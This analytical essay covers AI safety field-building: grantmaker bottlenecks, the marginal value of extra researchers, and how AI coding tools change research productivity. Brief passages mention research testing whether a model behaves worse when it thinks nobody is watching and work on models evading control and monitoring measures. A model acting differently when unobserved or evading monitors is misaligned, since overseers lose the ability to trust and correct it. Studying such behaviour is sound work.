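Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, says it regularly ends hiring rounds with fewer grantmakers than it planned. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it says it expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that person the money is usually held over to another year. It also had to close one of its calls for proposals to give staff more time to start new organisations.

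Not all readers were convinced. One divided about 1,400 full-time safety workers by 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers for each, or perhaps three organisations of ordinary size. That didn't sound like too much work to the reader. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that 1,400 was probably an underestimate, and that the ratio leaves out people who could work on safety if somebody funded them. The employee added that finding a founder and helping to start an organisation takes much longer than judging an application. The reader accepted the point about founders but still thought that some grantmakers might do more good by working on projects themselves.

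The writer Scott Alexander had a more practical objection. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary grantmakers move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Coefficient Giving answered that organisations can have funding gaps for many reasons, including Coefficient Giving's own queue, and that the funder wants grantmakers who develop strategy as well as judge applications.

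It also said it often hires people straight out of university, but can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. So the shortage of grantmakers is also partly a shortage of supervisors. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* adds that the job has no well-developed entry route and is hard to get without both professional experience and knowledge of AI safety.

A funder could test whether it is too cautious in hiring by asking several promising job candidates it rejected to evaluate 50 old grant applications. If their decisions mostly match its staff's, the funder could probably hire some of them, at least to handle simple renewals.

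The shortage also makes it harder to tell whether hiring has stalled for lack of money. An organisation whose funding application is waiting in a queue can't pay a new researcher, so its director will truthfully say that it lacks money, even though funders may have plenty. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving is more than doubling its donations in 2026, and another funder, Macroscopic, is more than tripling its own. On Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd said that some projects that deserve money don't get it, and not necessarily because money is short. Founders often can't work out how to reach the people who advise funders.

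To tell whether the field lacks grantmakers or money, one can ask funders how much money they had left at the end of the year and how many good proposals they had not yet examined. If both numbers are high, the field lacks grantmakers. If funders spent everything and still rejected good proposals, it lacks money.

### Less work for juniors

AI tools seem to be making senior people even more valuable. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept bad code that someone later has to rewrite. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with research taste who can direct AI systems. AI agents have improved a lot since those interviews, so the change may come at the early end of that range.

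This is again an impression, and it concerns programming more than research. Experiments can measure whether the tools help senior people more. Young people may also have an advantage that the employers overlooked. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that many of them are especially good with the newest tools because they use them constantly.

If employers do hire fewer juniors, they may save time now, but the field will have fewer supervisors later. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, since a junior it trains for four years can leave for a competitor. In the model, halving the number of juniors lowers annual growth in the number of seniors from 19% to 11%. AI tools could make up for that if they also cut juniors' training from four years to about 2.3.

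## How to estimate what one more researcher adds

Standard economic models of research imply that a new researcher, even one with a job and a supervisor, adds less to progress than the average existing researcher. Some of the newcomer's work duplicates what others are doing, some has to wait for earlier results or for compute, and other people have already solved the easiest problems. Whether recruiting more people is a good way to speed up alignment depends largely on how much less each new researcher adds.

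### From headcount to progress

If yearly progress $Y$ varies as $R^a$, where $R$ is the number of researchers, the exponent $a$ sets the size of the discount. With $a = 0.5$, doubling the staff multiplies progress by $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$, a gain of 41%. What a single extra person adds is the slope of this curve:

$$\frac{dY}{dR} = a\,\frac{Y}{R}$$

$Y/R$ is the average output per researcher, so one more researcher of average ability adds $a$ times that average. In a field of 1,000 people with $a = 0.5$, the next recruit adds half the average researcher's output, or 0.05% of the field's yearly progress.

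| $a$ | One more researcher adds, relative to the average | Doubling the staff adds | Staff needed to double progress | Years to reach that staff at 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 15% | 32 times | 16 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 4 times | 6 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 68% | 2.5 times | 4 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 times | 3 |

The safety field has probably grown by 20% to 30% a year, so the last column shows roughly how long recruitment alone would take to double the speed of alignment research. A common mistake is to credit each recruit with the field's average output per researcher, which overstates the recruit's contribution fivefold if $a$ is 0.2.

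### Duplication, and ideas that get harder to find

Two different effects can make extra researchers less useful. One is duplication. If three teams test similar ways to stop a model from deceiving its users, the second and third mostly confirm what the first found (which has some value, but less than a new result). The other is that ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate both effects with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

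$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level a technology has reached, $I$ is research input, such as the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ reflects duplication at any one moment, so it corresponds to $a$ if people are the only input. The exponent $\beta$ reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both exponents are 0.5, then once $A$ has grown fourfold, the same staff produces half the percentage growth it used to, because $4^{-0.5} = 0.5$. Restoring the old growth rate then requires four times the staff.

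Many published estimates give only the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, the long-run growth of $A$ for each 1% of growth in research input. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses $r = 1.25$ for software, based on Erdil and colleagues' work. This ratio doesn't help in deciding whether to hire someone this year, because $\lambda = 0.8$ with $\beta = 0.64$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ with $\beta = 0.16$ both give 1.25.

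Estimates of $\lambda$ are fairly pessimistic. A 2020 meta-analysis, which Erdil and colleagues cite as evidence of strong duplication, found an average exponent of around 0.2. However, it also found some publication bias, and the exponent tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labour. Those studies are the relevant ones for a headcount, so 0.2 is probably too low here, though it's hard to say by how much.

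The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the whole American economy. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) reports that spending on intellectual property has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or falling. Ekerdt and Wu think part of this decline occurred because research drew in less able people as it employed a larger share of the workforce, rather than because ideas got harder to find. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. They inferred ability from earnings, partly by comparing people who left research with those who stayed. Those who left had earned less, which suggests that researchers who are close to leaving, or who only just chose to join, are less able than average.

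If this also applied to AI safety, a new recruit would add less than $a$ times the average. But most of the fall that Ekerdt and Wu found came from the expansion of college education, which has no obvious counterpart in AI safety. The field is also better paid and better known than it was ten years ago, so its recruits could well be stronger.

### Why nobody has a good exponent for alignment

Estimating $\lambda$ for alignment requires data on research input and progress over time, and both are missing. Research input could be measured by counting the staff of dedicated safety organisations or everyone who writes safety papers. Erdil and colleagues warn that this choice matters most in new fields, where a narrow measure can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a low base. They add that often no measure of input explains progress better than assuming that research effort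 has no effect.

They also quote earlier economists who wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they didn't know how to count all the relevant research. Better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped lower the price. Alignment researchers similarly benefit from work in ordinary machine learning that no safety headcount includes.

Even for capabilities research, where progress is easier to measure, a simple calculation gives a very wide range. The quickest method divides the growth rate of output by that of input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, while staff at frontier companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3. Dividing the logarithms of these factors gives an $r$ between $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$ and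 $\ln 10/\ln 2 \approx 3.3$.

The staff figures also include people who do no research, and compute grew quickly over the same years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that the growth in compute probably biases estimates of $r$ upward, because some inventions help mainly at large scale. Part of the apparent return to research is therefore a return to compute.

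Applying the same method to alignment with papers as the output is nearly circular, because more researchers write more papers whether or not they make progress. The number of safety papers grew by about 33% a year between 2018 and 2023, while staff grew by 20% to 30%. Dividing the first rate by the second, again in logarithms, gives a ratio of 1.1 to 1.6. This would be very encouraging if papers measured progress, but we would expect a ratio near 1 even if the additional papers were worthless.

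### Work that has to happen in sequence

The exponent also hides a limit on how fast any number of people can finish. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, illustrated this limit in *A note about differential technological development*. In Soares's example, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years each, and each step in a strand depends on the one before. With $N$ researchers, the work takes about

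$$T = \max\left(\frac{1000}{N},\ 25\right) \text{ years}$$

Twenty researchers need 50 years to finish the work. Forty need 25, because four of them can follow the strands while the other 36 finish the remaining 900 person-years. Adding researchers beyond 40 saves no time, because the strands still take 25 years.

Soares used the example to argue against research that advances alignment and capabilities together. If very capable AI is 26 years away and such research brings it two years closer, only 24 years remain. The longest strand then can't finish in time, even if the research completes all 900 person-years of the other work.

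In the example, an extra researcher adds far more by starting a strand that nobody has begun than by becoming the 41st person elsewhere, because each year that strand waits delays the end by a year. Soares expects theoretical work and the search for the right concepts to be sequential, whereas many people can study the behaviour of current models in parallel.

Soares has also complained that strong alignment researchers rarely speed each other up, because each tends to start a new direction. Soares guesses that support staff and close collaborators can make one such researcher about twice as fast. If adding one helper to each strand doubled its speed, each strand would take 12.5 years, and the field could use 80 people before further recruits stopped saving time.

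The numbers are made up, as Soares says, and nobody seems to have measured how much alignment work is sequential. One reader suggested checking how much important discoveries in other fields depended on earlier steps. That would be useful, although the result might depend heavily on which discoveries one picks.

Other readers questioned whether alignment needs long strands. One pointed out that the examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, and that engineering work is much easier to divide, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Soares's side replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that many engineers become useful once somebody has worked out how to do alignment in principle. Another reader suggested that a practical "craft" of alignment might be good enough for each generation of AI, which could then help researchers align the next.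 This would replace one 25-year strand with several short ones, as long as capabilities don't advance faster than the craft.

A more mathematical objection is that ten researchers working on ten competing directions can succeed as soon, on average, as ten who divide the work on one direction perfectly. Suppose that any one of several directions could solve the problem, and that each would take one researcher 30 years on average, with independent, exponentially distributed finishing times. With $n$ directions, the first success then comes after $30/n$ years on average.

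This gives each direction a 3% chance of success in its very first year, which seems too generous for deep theory. If every direction instead needs at least 10 years, followed by a random period of 20 years on average, the expected time is

$$10 + \frac{20}{n} \text{ years}$$

One direction takes 30 years, ten take 12, and a hundred take 10.2. The first few extra people save years, but later ones save almost no time. The objection is therefore a good reason to start many directions, but Soares's limit still holds as long as there is some minimum time.

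AI could shorten the strands themselves, because a model can think faster than a person and work around the clock. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* roughly estimates that, on early-2023 hardware, each AI researcher could do 15 months of work in one month. At that rate, a 25-year strand would take 20 months. The post acknowledges that the key input, how much text a model has to produce to match one second of a researcher's work, is more or less made up. If people have to check each step, their speed will again limit how fast the work goes.

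### People and compute

Researchers on many alignment projects also have to wait for experiments. Anthropic explains that to fix an alignment failure, they have to think of a remedy, test it, and make sure it works in unfamiliar situations and leaves the model's general abilities intact. Each round takes a long time. A second researcher can't make a training run finish sooner, but might design a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

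Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. With research compute $K$ and labour $L$, research effort is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute. If $\sigma$ is above 1, people can largely make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back the other. The table shows what happens when the number of people rises and compute stays the same, with equal weights and equal starting amounts (both invented), and before any loss to duplication.

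| $\sigma$ | Research effort with twice the people | Research effort with ten times the people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| Near 0 | No change | No change |

The first three rows hardly differ for a small expansion, but $\sigma$ matters a great deal for a large one. At $\sigma = 0.5$, even an unlimited number of people could only double research effort.

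The top and bottom rows correspond to the two estimates in Whitfill and Wu's (2025) *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave $\sigma = 2.58$, which means that people and compute can easily replace each other.

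Their second model accounts for experiments becoming more expensive as the best models grow. It uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and the estimate of $\sigma$ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra people achieve nothing without extra experiments.

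The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which the ratio was 9 to 1, with experiments taking 90% of research and development compute and final training runs 10%. An error in the ratio wouldn't change the estimates if it was the same every year, but if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

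A 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still left open the possibility that a lack of compute for experiments could slow AI progress.

Budget shares give a cruder estimate of what people add. If an organisation spends its money well and can buy as much of each input as it likes, 1% more of an input raises research effort by roughly 1% times that input's share of the budget. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this reasoning for research in general, where labour makes up about 70% of costs. For training AI models, Cunningham and colleagues cite a labour share of around a third.

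Ten percent more people would thus raise research effort by about 7% in an ordinary field and about 3% at a frontier company. At a safety nonprofit that spends 80% of its budget on staff (an invented figure), the gain would be about 8%. Duplicated work reduces all three gains. The method underestimates the gain where organisations can't hire the people they want at the going salary, because people are then worth more than their share of the budget suggests. Headcount caps and the shortage of senior researchers make this likely in AI safety.

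Whitfill and Wu's second model applies to alignment only if alignment experiments have to be run near frontier scale. A company that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousand times smaller can run a thousand times as many on the same budget.

### How much safety research needs frontier models

A 2026 study tested this by looking at 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025, taken from three yearly reviews of the field. For each, an OpenAI language model judged how far the central result depended on the most capable AI of its time. It could score 477 of them:

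- 2.7% (13 contributions) needed a frontier model. One example was a method that trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, which OpenAI demonstrated on o1.
- 32.9% benefited from stronger models, but their authors had also established the main result on weaker ones.
- 64.4% did without frontier models. Most of these used smaller or older models, and 12.4% of all scored contributions didn't depend on access to any model.

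These results suggest that a safety researcher with modest compute and publicly available models can do most kinds of published work, though this varies a lot by subfield. All 43 theoretical contributions and 86.5% of those on interpretability did without frontier models, but 62.5% of those on evaluations benefited from stronger models. Work on controlling and monitoring untrustworthy AI had the largest share that needed frontier models, at 8.9%, presumably because a weak model can do little to evade these measures.

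Highly cited work depends more on strong models than other work does. Among the 96 scored contributions with the most citations per year, 7.3% needed frontier models, 47.9% benefited from stronger models and 44.8% did without them. The 7.3% is only seven contributions, so its 95% range is about 4% to 14%. The gap may also partly reflect the fame of the models, since a paper about a widely used model will attract more readers than an equally good one about an old model.

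As a rough calculation, suppose that a researcher without frontier access can do all of the work that needs none, gets half the value from work that benefits from stronger models, and can do none of the rest. The half is invented. This researcher can produce

$$0.644 + 0.5 \times 0.329 \approx 81\%$$

of the value of a colleague with full access. With the shares for highly cited work, the figure is 69%. Lack of access is therefore a real handicap, but for most researchers it seems smaller than the likely loss from duplication.

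The scoring has clear weaknesses. The study's author checked only ten contributions by hand and agreed with the language model on five. On the other five, their scores differed by one level, and the model's score was higher on four, so the 32.9% is more likely too high than too low. None of the disagreements involved the top level, but only 2.7% of contributions were scored at that level, so a sample of ten would probably include none. The author also had the model score 100 contributions under three versions of the instructions. The share that needed frontier models stayed between 0% and 5%, while the share that benefited from stronger models ranged from 30% to 40%.

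A bigger problem is that the study could only include published research. Researchers without access to frontier models usually choose questions that don't require it, and projects that fail for lack of access don't produce papers. The study also misses work that companies keep secret. The 2.7% is the share of published research that needed frontier models, and the share of the most important open problems that need them could be much higher.

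### Measuring what researchers produce

All of these estimates would be easier to make with a good measure of output. García, Garriga and Zimmermann (2025) note that publications and citations are the most common measures, and economists disagree about which is better. A good record can also mislead, because by their description research performance depends on luck, including editors' tastes and fads, as well as on ability and choices such as co-authors and topic. A funder who hires a researcher with a lucky paper shouldn't expect the luck to repeat.

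| Measure | What it captures | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Activity, including work nobody has used yet | Splitting one result into three papers triples the count |
| Citations | Other researchers' attention | Recent papers have had little time to collect them, and blog posts are hard to track |
| Adopted methods | Effects on real AI systems | Companies keep some methods secret and prefer those that also improve the product |
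| Benchmark scores | Progress on a defined failure, such as deception | Researchers can improve the score without fixing the failure in other situations |

The number of a researcher's methods that companies adopt is probably the measure closest to what matters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that alignment researchers helped develop, spread to every major AI company. But it also made chatbots much more useful, so its popularity overstates how much it did for safety. Theoretical work, by contrast, may take decades to reach a product, and until then it would add nothing to a count of adopted methods.

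Benchmarks work best for problems whose solutions a computer can score. Anthropic notes that public benchmarks exist for deception and for jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety training), but that other problems are hard to score, such as supervising a system on tasks that people can't judge well. Paying researchers for benchmark gains would draw them away from these hard-to-score problems.

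None of the four measures is the same as alignment progress, which is an increase in the chance that methods will keep increasingly capable systems from doing harm. A thousand good papers could leave that chance unchanged if they all address failures that companies would have fixed anyway. A somewhat better estimate comes from asking when a result would have appeared without its author. If another team was six months behind, the author let people use the result about six months earlier, however many citations the paper has.

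Output is also very unevenly distributed among researchers. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* reports a representative survey of American professors that asked how much they would pay for more funding and research time, and their answers imply that research productivity is highly skewed. The answers reflect professors' beliefs about their own productivity, which may be wrong, but few people who have worked in research will find the result surprising.

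Suppose the top 10% of safety researchers produce half of all progress. On average, each of them then produces as much as five average researchers, and each of the others produces about 0.56 times the average. A typical recruit therefore adds much less than the average suggests. This uneven distribution also makes small samples unreliable. A group of 20 random recruits has a 12% chance of including nobody from the top 10%, so a programme could look like a failure through bad luck alone.

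A worked example with invented inputs shows how to value a particular recruit. Take $a = 0.5$ and a newcomer who is 70% as productive as the average researcher. The newcomer takes up a tenth of the time of a senior researcher who is worth three average ones, which costs 0.3. The net gain each year is

$$0.5 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.2$$

of an average researcher's output. Hiring another senior researcher adds $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, or more than seven times as much. With $a = 0.2$ both figures fall by 60%, but the ratio between them stays the same, so a funder can compare the two hires without knowing the exponent.

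The newcomer looks much better over a longer period. Suppose that half of such recruits become senior after four years and the other half become average researchers who no longer need supervision. The expected gain over ten years is

$$4 \times 0.2 + 6 \times (0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5) = 6.8$$

years of an average researcher's output, compared with only 0.4 over the first two years. Two funders who agree on every input can therefore still disagree about training juniors, if one of them expects the decisive years for alignment to be the next two.

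## How to measure what AI tools do for researchers' productivity

AI tools can add to research capacity much as hiring does. If every safety researcher worked 1.56 times as fast, the field would get as much done as if its headcount had grown 25% a year for two years, without needing more supervisors. But most published figures on AI and productivity measure something easier to count than this speed-up.

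An AI tool can have different effects on the time a task takes, the volume of code, the number of projects finished and research progress. For example, a researcher might test whether a model behaves worse when its prompt suggests that nobody is watching. With an AI tool, coding the test might take one hour instead of ten, and the code may be three times as long as a hand-written version. The whole study may take five weeks instead of six, so the researcher finishes more projects in a year. Research progress depends on whether anyone learns how to prevent the behaviour, which may not happen even if coding is ten times faster.

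### From a faster task to a faster job

Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. A week's work then takes $0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64$ weeks, so the whole job becomes $1/0.64 \approx 1.56$ times faster. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the speed-up of the whole job is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

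| Coding's share of time before AI | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The share in the formula must be the share of time the task took before the researcher had AI. In the example, coding takes only $0.04/0.64$, or 6%, of the researcher's time once they have AI. Someone who put 6% into the formula would get a speed-up of 1.06 and conclude that AI hardly helps.

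AI tools can also create new work, which offsets some of the gain. If checking the AI's code takes time equal to 10% of the old working week, the speed-up falls from 1.56 to 1.35. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company once its staff were producing much more code.

### METR's trials

The best-known randomised trial of AI coding tools is now mostly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers on 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed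 it had cut it by 20%.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the study's slowdown finding three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance. The participant had also kept some tasks out of the trial because those tasks felt too important or daunting to risk having to do them without AI.

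This second problem became much worse in METR's next trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
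| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

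A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this bias could be. Suppose developers have tasks that would take 100 hours without AI. They submit 60 hours of these, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and hold back the other 40, on which AI makes them three times as fast. With AI, all the tasks take $57.6 + 13.3 \approx 71$ hours, so the true speed-up is 1.41, while the trial finds 1.04. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reweights the real data and arrives at about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour large effects.

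METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR (2026) explains that people take on extra, often less important tasks because AI makes them quick. On one value question, the median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. Models have improved a lot since the survey, so its figures for 2026 are probably too low for current tools.

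### What Anthropic's code figures measure

Anthropic publishes more about its own use of AI than most companies. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

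In May, Anthropic could attribute over 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude. This figure probably understates Claude's share, because some of the lines Anthropic couldn't attribute came from other automatic tools. Company leaders were already saying 90% or more at the time, but they included scripts and experimental code. Part of an apparent rise from 80% to 90% could therefore come from a change in definition.

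The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up engineers. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 10 and leaves 90 to Claude, Claude's share is 90% but output hasn't changed. The share is also 90% if the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 900. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive at a 90% share, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

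The amount of code per engineer is more informative. At Anthropic, it was 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out by how much. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code still required the same amount of other work, code output could at most have doubled, even if coding now took no time. Researchers must therefore be producing more code for each hour of thinking, planning and writing, and their overall gain depends on what the extra code is worth.

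Kwa's simplest model assumes that a researcher's output grows as

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ the share of time that coding took before AI. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, researchers produce 2.8 times as much. Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, and the answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range. Allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code lowers it to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function, which is a shaky estimate from the 2025 trial, the result is 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree.

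The value of $\beta$ matters more than most of these refinements. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. If coding took only 30% of researchers' time, the simplest model gives 1.9 instead of 2.8. Anthropic could settle the value of $\beta$ with old calendars or a short staff survey.

Kwa's method works much less well for the newest figure, $M = 45$. The simplest model gives 6.7, but the same range of assumptions that gave 2.75 to 2.91 at $M = 8$ now gives 3.7 to 12. The earlier result barely depended on how easily code replaces other work only because 8 is close to $e^2 \approx 7.4$, where the effects nearly cancel. The simplest model also implies that each researcher's real output more than doubled between one quarter and the next, which is hard to believe. More likely, agents now write a great deal of code that nobody would have paid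 a person to write, or Anthropic counted differently in the filing.

Some of this extra code is useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the company had never thought the problem worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting the fixes as four years of saved work overstates the benefit.

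### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure that covers research as well as code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to see how much of AI development is done by AI. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

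IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal records, chat messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it. The rating scale, which Epoch AI proposed, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. No category reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

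This is better evidence about research than a count of lines, but it has weaknesses. Claude is rating Claude's work, so it would be useful to have staff rate a sample of the tasks without knowing Claude's ratings. The July tasks also include work that people took on only because AI had made it easy. And the jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change, since a small improvement can move many tasks just over the threshold for "led".

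The 26% also doesn't measure how much time Claude saves. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time and now take a tenth of that, while all other work takes as long as before. The speed-up is then $1/(0.74 + 0.026) \approx 1.31$. If Claude also cuts a third off the time spent on the 64% of work where it only collaborates, the speed-up rises to about 1.8. The speed-up thus depends mostly on work that Claude doesn't lead, which the 26% figure doesn't cover.

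### More code, but how much more finished work?

Much of the extra code that researchers write with AI may not help them finish projects. Kwa reports that METR's staff use AI to produce a lot of code they wouldn't write by hand, such as code to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other or to redo all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

Outside engineering, Anthropic describes an explosion of new ideas, tools and simulations from staff who work with its strongest models, far more than the company has the capacity to pursue. Counting ideas or prototypes would overstate the gain, much as counting lines of code does.

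An organisation that records how much code its staff write and how many projects they finish could check Kwa's model. Suppose its staff write four times as much code as before AI but finish only 1.5 times as many projects (invented numbers). Finished projects then grow roughly as code to the power of $\ln 1.5/\ln 4 \approx 0.29$, well below the 0.5 that Kwa used. At that rate, eight times the code would yield about 1.8 times the finished work instead of 2.8. The project count would understate the gain if projects had also become more ambitious, and overstate it if staff had started to split one project into two.

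Safety research groups could collect similar data fairly easily by recording when each project started and ended and whether anyone outside the group used the result. Counting papers alone would repeat the mistake of counting code, because AI also makes papers quicker to write.

### From faster engineers to faster progress

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI makes engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast. The figure is widely repeated, but he gave it as a best guess without a supporting argument. Engineering here includes deciding what to build and meeting with other engineers. Greenblatt put overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times its speed without AI, because engineering is one part of the labour and progress also needs compute and data. Quoting 1.6 as the speed-up of AI research therefore overstates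 the gain he estimated by a factor of three to four.

The estimate is based on an unusually good question: how much faster would you have to work without AI tools to be indifferent between that and having them? Greenblatt thought that asking how many times longer your current work would take without AI might give answers of 3 to 20, because people have already moved to tasks where AI helps most. The estimate predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, so it is out of date for current tools.

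People who agree on how much AI speeds up workers can still disagree about how much it speeds up progress. Kwa, using a formula from Greenblatt, calculated that researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive for AI research and development to double in speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling the speed of overall AI progress would take a productivity gain of about 5 times. It also disputes Anthropic's much higher estimate that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain the company had observed. Anthropic's researchers had reported a gain of about 4 times in a poll, so the company's estimate implies a gain of about 40 times.

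If progress grows as a power of researchers' productivity, each of these views implies a different exponent. The table applies each exponent to Kwa's estimate of 2.5.

| Productivity gain needed to double the pace | Implied exponent | Speed-up if researchers are 2.5 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 0.55 | 1.66 |
| 5 times | 0.43 | 1.48 |
| 40 times | 0.19 | 1.19 |

By August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR, which had access to internal data, was less sure. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

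Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ABC News relayed a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before, but the company's staff also grew very quickly, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

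### Choosing between trials, surveys and logs

No single method is good at measuring all four quantities, and the usual errors run in different directions.

| Method | What it costs | Typical error | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Pay for every task, and slow work whenever AI is off limits | Too low, if people keep their most AI-dependent tasks out | To measure time saved on well-defined tasks |
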